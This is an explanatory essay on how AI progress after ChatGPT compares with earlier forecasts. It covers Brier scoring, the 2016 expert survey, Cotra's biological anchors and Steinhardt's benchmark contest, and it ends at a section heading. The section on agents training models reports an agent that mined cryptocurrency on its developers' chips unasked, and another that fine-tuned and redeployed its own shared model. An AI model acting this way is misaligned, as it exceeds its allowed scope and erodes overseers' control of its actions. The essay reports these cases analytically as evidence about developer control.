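# AI progress in the four years after ChatGPT, compared with earlier forecasts

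## How AI forecasts are made and scored, and what it means for an agent to train a model

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. For years before that, researchers had answered surveys about when machines would write school essays or fold laundry, forecasters had put probabilities on AI systems' future test results, and a few analysts had built models that used trends in computing power to estimate when AI would reach certain milestones. Using those forecasts and the ones made in the following four years, we can ask fairly precisely whether AI progressed faster after November 2022 than people had expected, and how one would know.

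*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, states that AI has kept surprising experts for more than a decade. Levermore (2023) scored the short-range predictions from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and judged them fairly good. They scored 0.21 on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every question gets 0.25. Both findings can be true because they rest on different forecasts, chosen in different ways and judged by different rules.

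### What people forecast

The simplest forecast is a date for a milestone. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports a median answer of 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date experts expected therefore differs by thirteen years depending on which survey is used.

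Other forecasters predict a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. For example, they might predict what share of a set of maths problems the best model will solve by next June. Such a forecast is easy to check, though a high score may mean less than it seems to. Some forecasters give a probability, such as a 30% chance that a certain product appears by December. Others write a scenario, a dated story of how events unfold. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Scenarios are hard to score. A story with twenty independent steps, each 90% likely, has only about a 12% chance of coming true in full, so it is too harsh to mark the whole story wrong for one missed step. It is also too generous to praise the author because three steps came true.

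Sarma and colleagues describe the weaknesses of these forecasting methods in a review that they had language models mostly draft and then checked themselves. Surveys reach people who know the technology but have no track record of predicting it. Prediction markets, where people bet money on outcomes, react quickly to news but work poorly for questions decades away, because a bettor's money stays locked up until the question closes. Compute models estimate when computing power will reach a threshold, often a guess at how much computation the human brain does, and modest changes to that guess shift the date by decades. Extending a trend line works only as long as the trend continues.

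The wording of a question can change the forecast. Levermore quotes the 2016 survey's organisers: when they asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40 years away, but when they asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. The organisers thought that asking for the chance by a given date consistently produced later forecasts. Levermore sampled ten of the narrower questions and found that it often did, but not consistently. It gave later dates for five, made no difference for three and gave earlier dates for two.

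People also forecast different things under the same name. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people widely use it, and when it shows up in productivity or jobs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI at roughly human level across most work. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

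### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she may have been foolish or merely unlucky. One case cannot settle which. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

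Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to ten different events. If one of them happens, her average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, which is very good. If three happen, it is (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01)/10 = 0.25, the score she could have got with no knowledge by saying 50% every time. Saying 30% for all ten would have scored 0.21 in that case. Forecasts chosen at random between 0% and 100% score 0.33 on average.

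Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, her expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. She can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when she announces what she believes, so exaggerating worsens her expected score. The second term depends on the question, which is why a Brier score means little unless we know the questions behind it. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability should expect a score of 0.25 on a fair coin flip, but about 0.01 on an event with a 1% chance. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) likewise warns that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, because some sets are harder.

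In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had AI systems forecast 287 real events, from company earnings to the weather. The best system's mean squared error was roughly 0.17, which is a respectable score on questions this hard but only about 31% below the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

Forecasters can also be judged on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of all the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 10%, about one in ten happens. The person above who said 30% ten times and saw three events happen was perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts didn't distinguish those three events from the other seven. Conversely, as Wang and colleagues point out, a forecaster who is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones can get a good Brier score while being overconfident. To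 check calibration, one sorts forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share that came true. This takes many forecasts, which AI forecasting rarely has. Levermore, for example, had only one milestone in his 90% group. AI milestones also tend to arrive together, because one advance in language models can settle half a dozen questions about text. Ten forecasts that came true may therefore be closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to ten.

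### Deciding what happened

These calculations require knowing whether the event occurred. Wang and colleagues therefore define a forecasting question as a yes-or-no statement with a resolution rule, which specifies the source used to decide the answer. One of their questions is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The source is a statistics release on 13 August. "AI will soon write good code" has no such rule, so its author and critics could still disagree ten years later about whether it came true.

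The 2016 survey, which falls in between, asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Nobody outside the laboratories can check that. Levermore relied instead on what laboratories had publicly shown, and his 90% range for how many of the 32 milestones had been reached was 7 to 15.

A rule fixed in advance does not remove every problem. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts rejected 8.1% of the questions they reviewed as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, even though an automated system had written them carefully to avoid such problems. When an expert rechecked 100 of the system's answers, two were clearly wrong and two were for questions that should have been cancelled. A precise rule also narrows what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues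 suspect that this is one reason forecasting platforms give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do, since a platform has to replace the broad idea with a list of tests, which is easier to satisfy.

Fixing the rule beforehand matters mainly because of hindsight. Once people know the outcome, it seems to have been predictable all along, and they read old, vague forecasts in its light. Hindsight can affect a test even when researchers try to keep it out. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier test of forecasting systems that filtered web pages to hide later information. The filter had access to the correct answers, and it blocked a legitimate award forecast, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result. Wang and colleagues instead set each question's threshold by a fixed formula from older data and screen pages without using the question or the answer,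 though they concede that some questions in their first release were written with outcomes visible.

People also remember forecasts selectively, quoting the ones that failed spectacularly or came true to the month and forgetting most of the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* supports its claim with underestimates, in which forecasters guessed too low on the 2021 benchmarks and then too low again. These misses are real, but Levermore, who examined a whole survey rather than a list of surprises, found faster progress than predicted in text and coding and slower progress in game playing and robotics. Judging whether AI beat expectations requires complete sets of forecasts, recorded in advance, and a count of the misses in both directions.

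### Models, weights and training

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a sentence, and produces an output, such as a reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kind, a neural network, as layers of connected units that pass numbers to each other. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. Training sets the weights, so programmers do not write the model's rules by hand. A computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

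The first and largest round of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiology images. It can be cheap, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. An agent working on one rented machine will not pre-train a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day), but it might well fine-tune a small open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights.

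An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The model outputs a command, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model as new input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition, which includes the phrase "little to no human oversight". The length of the tasks agents can finish this way later became a measure of progress, called the time horizon.

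When the best models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them, a problem called saturation. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Sarma and colleagues trace the best scores from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, with human experts at around 90%. Test questions can also leak into training data, in which case a good score may reflect memorization.

### A small pipeline

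A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns data into a working model. For example, a shop might want a model that sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and complaints.

1. Staff label 5,000 old messages by hand, and an engineer deletes duplicates and locks 500 of the messages away.
2. The engineer picks a model, perhaps a small open-weight language model.
3. A computer trains it on the remaining messages, adjusting the weights until its labels mostly agree with the staff's.
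4. The engineer runs it on the 500 locked-away messages. Suppose it gets 455 right, or 91%. If 60% of the messages are about billing, a one-line program that always answers "billing" would score 60%, so the real gain is 31 points.
5. The shop connects the model to its inbox and keeps checking. When it starts selling furniture, the messages change, the errors rise, and somebody has to train it again.

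Most mistakes in this process don't cause visible errors. If the engineer forgets to delete duplicates, for example, some test messages will also be in the training data, and the 91% will be too high. Apart from the labelling, nearly every step consists of writing and running code, which is what coding agents do. The shop may not need to train a model at all, because an existing language model might do well enough with a paragraph of instructions ("sort each message into one of these three groups").

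### When an agent trains a model

Public discussion conflates three different cases of an agent training a model. The simplest is an agent told to build a pipeline, for example to train a classifier on a set of messages. The only open question is whether the agent is good enough. *IWIBench* (2026) is an unusual variant of this case. Agents get tools to edit the weights of a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, directly, without ordinary training. They are told to make changes such as altering what a word means to the model, and the edited model is then tested on inputs the agent has not seen. The agent is following instructions here, even though rewriting another model's weights sounds alarming out of context.

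In the next case, the agent was told only what result to achieve, and it chose to train a model. In September 2026 the AI security lab Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, an experiment in which copies of one open-weight model ran both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had made up. The application initially scored 0% on the test queries. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent was told that users kept getting wrong answers on kelp queries, and then, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." The agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself.

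TechRadar's headline is slightly inaccurate, because a human did instruct the agent, though the instruction did not mention training. "Unasked training" is a fitting name for cases where an agent trains or alters a model although its instructions named only an outcome. The agent did not have to break into any system, because Irregular had given it the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. Agents proposed fine-tuning less often when the application itself offered a clear fix.

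In the last case, an agent did something its task did not require. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of an agent, ROME, during which a cloud firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, then matched the firewall's timestamps to episodes in which the agent had been running code. Among other things, the agent had used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, which no prompt had asked it to do. The team attributes the behaviour to the way reinforcement learning (training by reward) shaped the agent's use of tools, but this is an inference from logs and could be incomplete. The mining did not train a model, and it took computing power away from training.

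The cases are relevant to different forecasts. A 2021 prediction that machines would do the work of machine-learning engineers by some date should be tested by how well agents build pipelines when told to. Cryptocurrency mining by an agent is almost no evidence about that, but it is a good deal of evidence about how well developers control what they build. Unasked training is relevant to both, though it isn't always clear what counts as unasked. If the kelp repository had contained a working manual that the agent could have pasted into the application's instructions, one engineer might still call fine-tuning a reasonable repair, while another would say that the task never needed it.

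## 2016 to 2020: what researchers and compute models predicted

The survey Levermore scored is one of the few large sets of AI forecasts old enough to check. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016. All had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation offered payment for about 12 minutes of work and didn't mention the subject, so that replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about AI's future. Of the researchers emailed, 352 (21%) replied. Those who didn't reply had spent somewhat longer in the field, 11.1 years on average against 8.6, and had more citations, though Grace and colleagues consider the differences small.

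### What the researchers expected

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of the 32 narrow tasks, which range from folding laundry to proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. Each researcher saw four tasks, picked at random. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Between 24 and 52 people considered each task, so the median for one of the two wordings may rest on only one or two dozen answers.

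In their median answers to the first question, the researchers gave AI a small chance of writing simple Python programs within 3 years (by 2019), an even chance within 10 years (by 2026) and a high chance within 20 years (by 2036).

The wording of the question also changed the forecasts for the narrow tasks. According to Grace (2017), the median respondent gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years under one wording, and 16 under the other. When Grace and colleagues averaged the forecasts from the two wordings, the count was 20.

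The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061. Six years later, in 2022, researchers gave almost the same date, 2060. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. When the organisers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 122 years, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

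One of the occupations in the survey was "AI researcher", so it included an early forecast of when machines would be able to do machine-learning research better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within 25 years (by 2041) and a 50% chance within 50 years (by 2066). Researchers who instead gave a probability for the next ten years had a median of 0%. These forecasts were about the whole job, so an agent that trains a small classifier when told to doesn't show that they were wrong.

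### How Levermore scored the tasks

Levermore used only the answers given in years, because the ten-year probabilities could not be checked until 2026. He made his judgements in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. Since "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year, he subtracted a year and checked what the researchers had forecast for the 5.5-year mark.

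He judged that ten of the tasks had been done. To find out how many the researchers had expected, he assigned each task a rough probability and added them up:

$$4(0.05) + 14(0.15) + 6(0.30) + 5(0.55) + 2(0.80) + 1(0.90) = 9.35$$

Four tasks had about a 5% chance each, fourteen had about 15%, and so on. Adding the probabilities gives the expected number of successes, even if the tasks tend to succeed together. If the 32 tasks were independent and the probabilities exactly right, the standard deviation would be about 2.2, so a count of seven or twelve would also have been unremarkable. The spread is wider when tasks depend on the same advances. Ten against nine is a good result, but it can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction.

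Some errors also cancel out in the total. The researchers had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being done within 5.5 years, and Levermore counted four of them as done. He also counted six of the twenty tasks with a chance between 10% and 49%. None of the four tasks that the researchers considered least likely had been done: deciphering a newly discovered language, proving publishable theorems, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a bestseller.

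Those six tasks account for most of the Brier score of 0.21. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about, so a task given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. The six happened despite counting as 10%, so they contribute 6 × 0.81 = 4.86 to the total error. Seven tasks at 50% contribute 7 × 0.25 = 1.75, and the other nineteen contribute less than 0.2 in total. Dividing the sum by 32 gives 0.21. Levermore says the rounding unfairly penalises the researchers, and interpolating between the dates would have given most of those six tasks a somewhat higher probability.

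He also tested whether the researchers had generally been too cautious or too bold. Moving every date 1.5 times later worsened the score to about 0.27, and moving every date 1.5 times earlier worsened it to 0.29. A factor of 1.2 also worsened it, to 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. This is reasonable evidence that the researchers did not get the overall speed badly wrong. However, five of the tasks had 50% dates of 5 or 5.5 years, just inside the cutoff, so a small delay pushes all five past it.

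It is less clear whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a worse score, 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. But he shuffled only once. The average over every possible shuffle, using his rounding rule, is about 0.27, so the researchers' advantage was smaller than his result suggested. A forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right number.

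### Where the researchers were wrong

The four tasks in Levermore's table that had passed their 50% date without success were all in games or robotics: beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. The tasks achieved early included text and coding tasks such as answering open-ended questions and writing Python code.

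The game results may be a poor guide to what AI could do. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of reaching the Angry Birds milestone within six years, and the game seems well suited to reinforcement learning because its controls are simple and its score is immediate. A likely explanation for the shortfall is that no leading laboratory tried very hard. Levermore counted only public results, so his total probably understates what was feasible.

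Levermore's judgements are also partly subjective, as he says. His first version gave a score of 0.19. He then changed his mind about two tasks, marking StarCraft as not done and explaining a game's moves as done. The number of tasks marked as done stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21. That increase is half the gap he had found between the scores of the original forecasts and the ones delayed by a factor of 1.2. He adds that success with dates a few years away may not carry over to dates decades away.

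### Five tasks in late 2026

Most of the 50% dates had passed by mid-2026. The judgements in the last column below are new and not Levermore's, though they use his public-demonstration standard. Other people could reasonably decide some of them differently. The dates come from the question about years and the percentages from the question about probabilities.

| Task | 50% date | Chance within ten years | Levermore, February 2023 | Late 2026 |
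|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | Not done | Done |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 50% | Done | Done |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | Not done | Done |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 50% | Not done | Probably done |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | End of 2021 | 55% | Not done | Not established |

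The largest miss was the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates with problems that are very hard but have known solutions. The researchers gave AI only a 10% chance of doing this task by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for about a year, so some may have leaked into the training data. Still, AI probably did the task about 25 years before the date by which the researchers gave it a 50% chance.

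Whether the Python task counts as done depends on how strictly one reads the question. The researchers were told to suppose that the system is given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but a language model trained on public code has already seen many sorting programs. If that disqualifies it, the task may never be scored as done, because nobody has much reason to build a model without that knowledge. Levermore counted such models anyway, and by his reading the task is now trivial. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) is about very large software projects whose results are easy to check, which go far beyond sorting a list.

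Levermore judged the essay milestone unmet shortly after a history teacher gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Current models write much better than that, and it would be odd not to count the milestone as met now. The 2016 question also requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which at the time meant software that looks for copied passages, not software that tries to detect AI writing. The judgement on translation is less certain because the question covers most kinds of text in most popular languages, and the judgement rests on general use rather than a controlled comparison.

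It is hard to tell from demonstration videos whether robots can fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee, which is the standard the researchers were forecasting. A robot that slowly folds a towel on a tidy table does not meet it. The researchers gave a 90% chance that robots would meet it by 2026. If robots still can't, the researchers were years too optimistic about robotics, while being decades too pessimistic about mathematics.

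### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" and when somebody could afford it. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25.

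Nobody knew how much computation that would need. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She called the several possible answers anchors, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, laid them out in a 2022 guide to her model. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOPs.

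| Anchor | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

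The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about $10^{21}$ ancestors alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, and added up their computation since the first neurons. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the biological figure, partly because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

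The three brain-sized networks have nearly two-thirds of the weight. Their training computation $C$ is roughly

$$C \approx F \times H \times D(N), \qquad D(N) \propto N^{0.8}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations the model performs while processing what a person would take in during one second. $D(N)$ is the number of training examples needed for a model with $N$ parameters. Doubling $N$ requires about 1.7 times as many examples. $H$ is the "effective horizon length", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse, which is different from the time horizon used to measure agents. $H$ is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months or more for learning to run a long research project. Cotra considered values from one second to $10^9$ seconds (about 32 years) and thought $H$ was the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

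The next step was to project how much computation a developer could afford. It depends on three trends, and Cotra made these assumptions:

- The amount of computation needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years, as researchers find better algorithms.
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, then levels off after falling by a factor of a million.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

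Multiplying these together gives an affordable amount of effective computation, $A(t)$, for each year $t$. The chance of having transformative AI by that year is then the weighted share of the anchors' estimates that fall below $A(t)$:

$$P(t) = \sum_i w_i \, P\big(C_i \le A(t)\big)$$

The model in Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She warned in the report that the numbers were "very much in flux".

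### Why she moved the date

In August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT, Cotra revised her 2020 forecast for transformative AI. Her median moved from about 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*), and her probability by 2036 rose from about 15% to 35%. She also gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

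The first reason she listed was that she had lowered the bar for what AI would need to do. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up work on everything else. In her example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

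This also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that training this ability would take a lot of compute. She still hadn't seen evidence that it would take less. But a coding model could accelerate AI research even if it learned inefficiently, as long as the work stayed close to its training data. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that something like a scaled-up language model would be enough.

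Another reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, equivalent to about eight years of price decline at the rate she assumed. Deep learning also had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, as it might have, and several benchmark results exceeded forecasters' expectations. She also thought profitable AI products would attract more research money, which would speed up progress in hardware and algorithms beyond past trends.

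Cotra acknowledged that social pressures could bias her estimate in either direction. A large revision would make her earlier self look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. She also had reasons to move her dates too early, because most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

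### The objection about brains

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the main objection, which came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that you can't infer much about how much computation an engineer will need from how much evolution used, or about methods nobody has invented yet from improvements to existing algorithms.

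One reply to the objection that brains are the wrong comparison is that the model can be useful even if AI arrives some other way. Epoch AI describes training one enormous network as an unusually brute-force method, so the date at which it becomes affordable can serve as a "soft upper bound". Transformative AI would come earlier if somebody found a cleverer method first. But treating the date as an upper bound weakens the forecast. An upper bound of 2050 is compatible with AI arriving in 2030, and Yudkowsky was arguing for dates earlier than Cotra's. The bound is soft because the brute-force method could fail, or regulation or a chip shortage could delay it.

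Six years later, the largest error in Cotra's model appears to be its assumption about algorithmic progress, which was unrelated to brains. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumptions with later measurements by Epoch AI and finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Overall, effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold she had expected.

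The medium-horizon anchor, $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 21 years, until 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 11 years, until 2031. This calculation leaves out the other anchors and Cotra's limits on prices and spending, but it shows that the assumed growth rate can affect the forecast more than most of the disagreement about brains.

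Her estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than general ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist had singled out that admission in his own critique, though his main complaint was that the model depended on hardware continuing to improve.

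Astral Codex Ten concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". This conclusion rests on newer forecasts, because economic growth has not sped up tenfold and nobody can yet score the date itself. People have, however, measured the growth rates used in the model. Cotra entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number rather than a range, so the model's 8% chance by 2030 did not account for the possibility that this number was badly wrong.

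## 2021 to November 2022: forecasts made just before ChatGPT

Nobody can yet check Cotra's date for transformative AI, but some forecasts from the same period could soon be checked. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI systems' scores on four benchmarks, starting with their scores in June 2022. Over the next fourteen months, other forecasters made numerical forecasts about AI winning mathematics medals, AI writing school essays and the price of training a model. Most of these forecasts underestimated language models.

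### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Steinhardt's research group offered $5,000 per benchmark, and 60 to 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for it. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check both the accuracy of their forecasts and their confidence in them.

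Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MMLU, the broad exam of academic knowledge, is multiple choice, and random guessing scores about 25%. MATH consists of problems from competitions for the best American high-school students, and the model has to produce the answer itself. Cotra notes in *Language models surprised us* (2023), an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that computer science students who tried MATH scored between 40% and 90%. The best model in early 2021 scored about 7%. MATH's creators had found that larger models did only slightly better, and they concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models.

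| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the outcome. The forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% in 2022 extremely unlikely. They had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the 2022 score nearly matched their forecast for 2025. The 52% figure had startled Steinhardt when he first saw it, because he thought it was too high.

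The 50.3% score on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on 30 June, the day the question closed. The best score before that was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic about 2022.

The misses may just mean that the forecasters weren't very good. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that with a wider distribution, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. The limit doesn't explain his miss on MATH, where he hadn't used the maximum width. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate MATH forecast with no such limit.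 The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score.

A jump this large had happened at least once before. On LAMBADA, an older test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. Few people have tried hard at a new benchmark, so a low score is weak evidence that it is difficult. A forecaster who started from cases like this would have spread their probabilities over a much wider range of MATH scores.

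Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-4, at the 66th percentile. Both were well within the range he considered likely. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74.2%.

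Two benchmarks are too few to show that anyone had learned to forecast. Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by accident. For MATH he had listed several possible improvements, including better training data and better step-by-step answers, and most of them happened. He had forgotten that the next models would train on more data as well as being larger. He had also overlooked that the next model to set a record could be worse in some respects than the previous one. The new record-holder's developers used much less specialised mathematical text than Google had used for Minerva.

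### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers again in mid-2022. Many thought it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer factual but open-ended questions better than an expert when the answers are easy to find on Google. Cotra argues that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both milestones within months, and concludes that the researchers were less accurate than they had been in 2016.

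The essay milestone is the more disputed of the two. Levermore marked it unmet in February 2023, but Cotra wrote several months later, after the release of GPT-4, which she says did well even in college courses. Both can be right if ChatGPT failed and GPT-4 passed, and in that case the researchers' forecast was still years too late. The survey's definition of "feasible" includes a one-year allowance, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the essay was arguably already feasible when the researchers made their forecasts.

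Levermore agreed with Cotra that AI had reached the milestone on open-ended questions. A stricter judge could object that ChatGPT often invented facts and sources, which a competent expert wouldn't do. It is a matter of opinion how often ChatGPT must be right to count as better than an expert. A resolution rule of the kind Wang and colleagues recommend would have set that threshold in advance.

Cotra's two examples also aren't enough to judge the 2022 survey's overall accuracy. If the researchers' 50% dates were well calibrated, AI should manage about half the tasks before those dates, so it would be easy to find two early examples. The examples are better evidence that the researchers underestimated progress in language specifically, as they had in 2016.

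Cotra also cites remarks by well-known researchers, because few of them had registered predictions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and said in 2023 that the progress had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a Senate committee that he and many others were surprised by systems like ChatGPT. People who weren't surprised had less reason to give interviews about it, so these remarks don't show how common the surprise was.

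The next survey is better evidence on that. Besides the 13-year shift in the HLMI date, Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A shift of decades after one year of progress suggests either that researchers learned a lot that year or that their earlier forecasts had little basis.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

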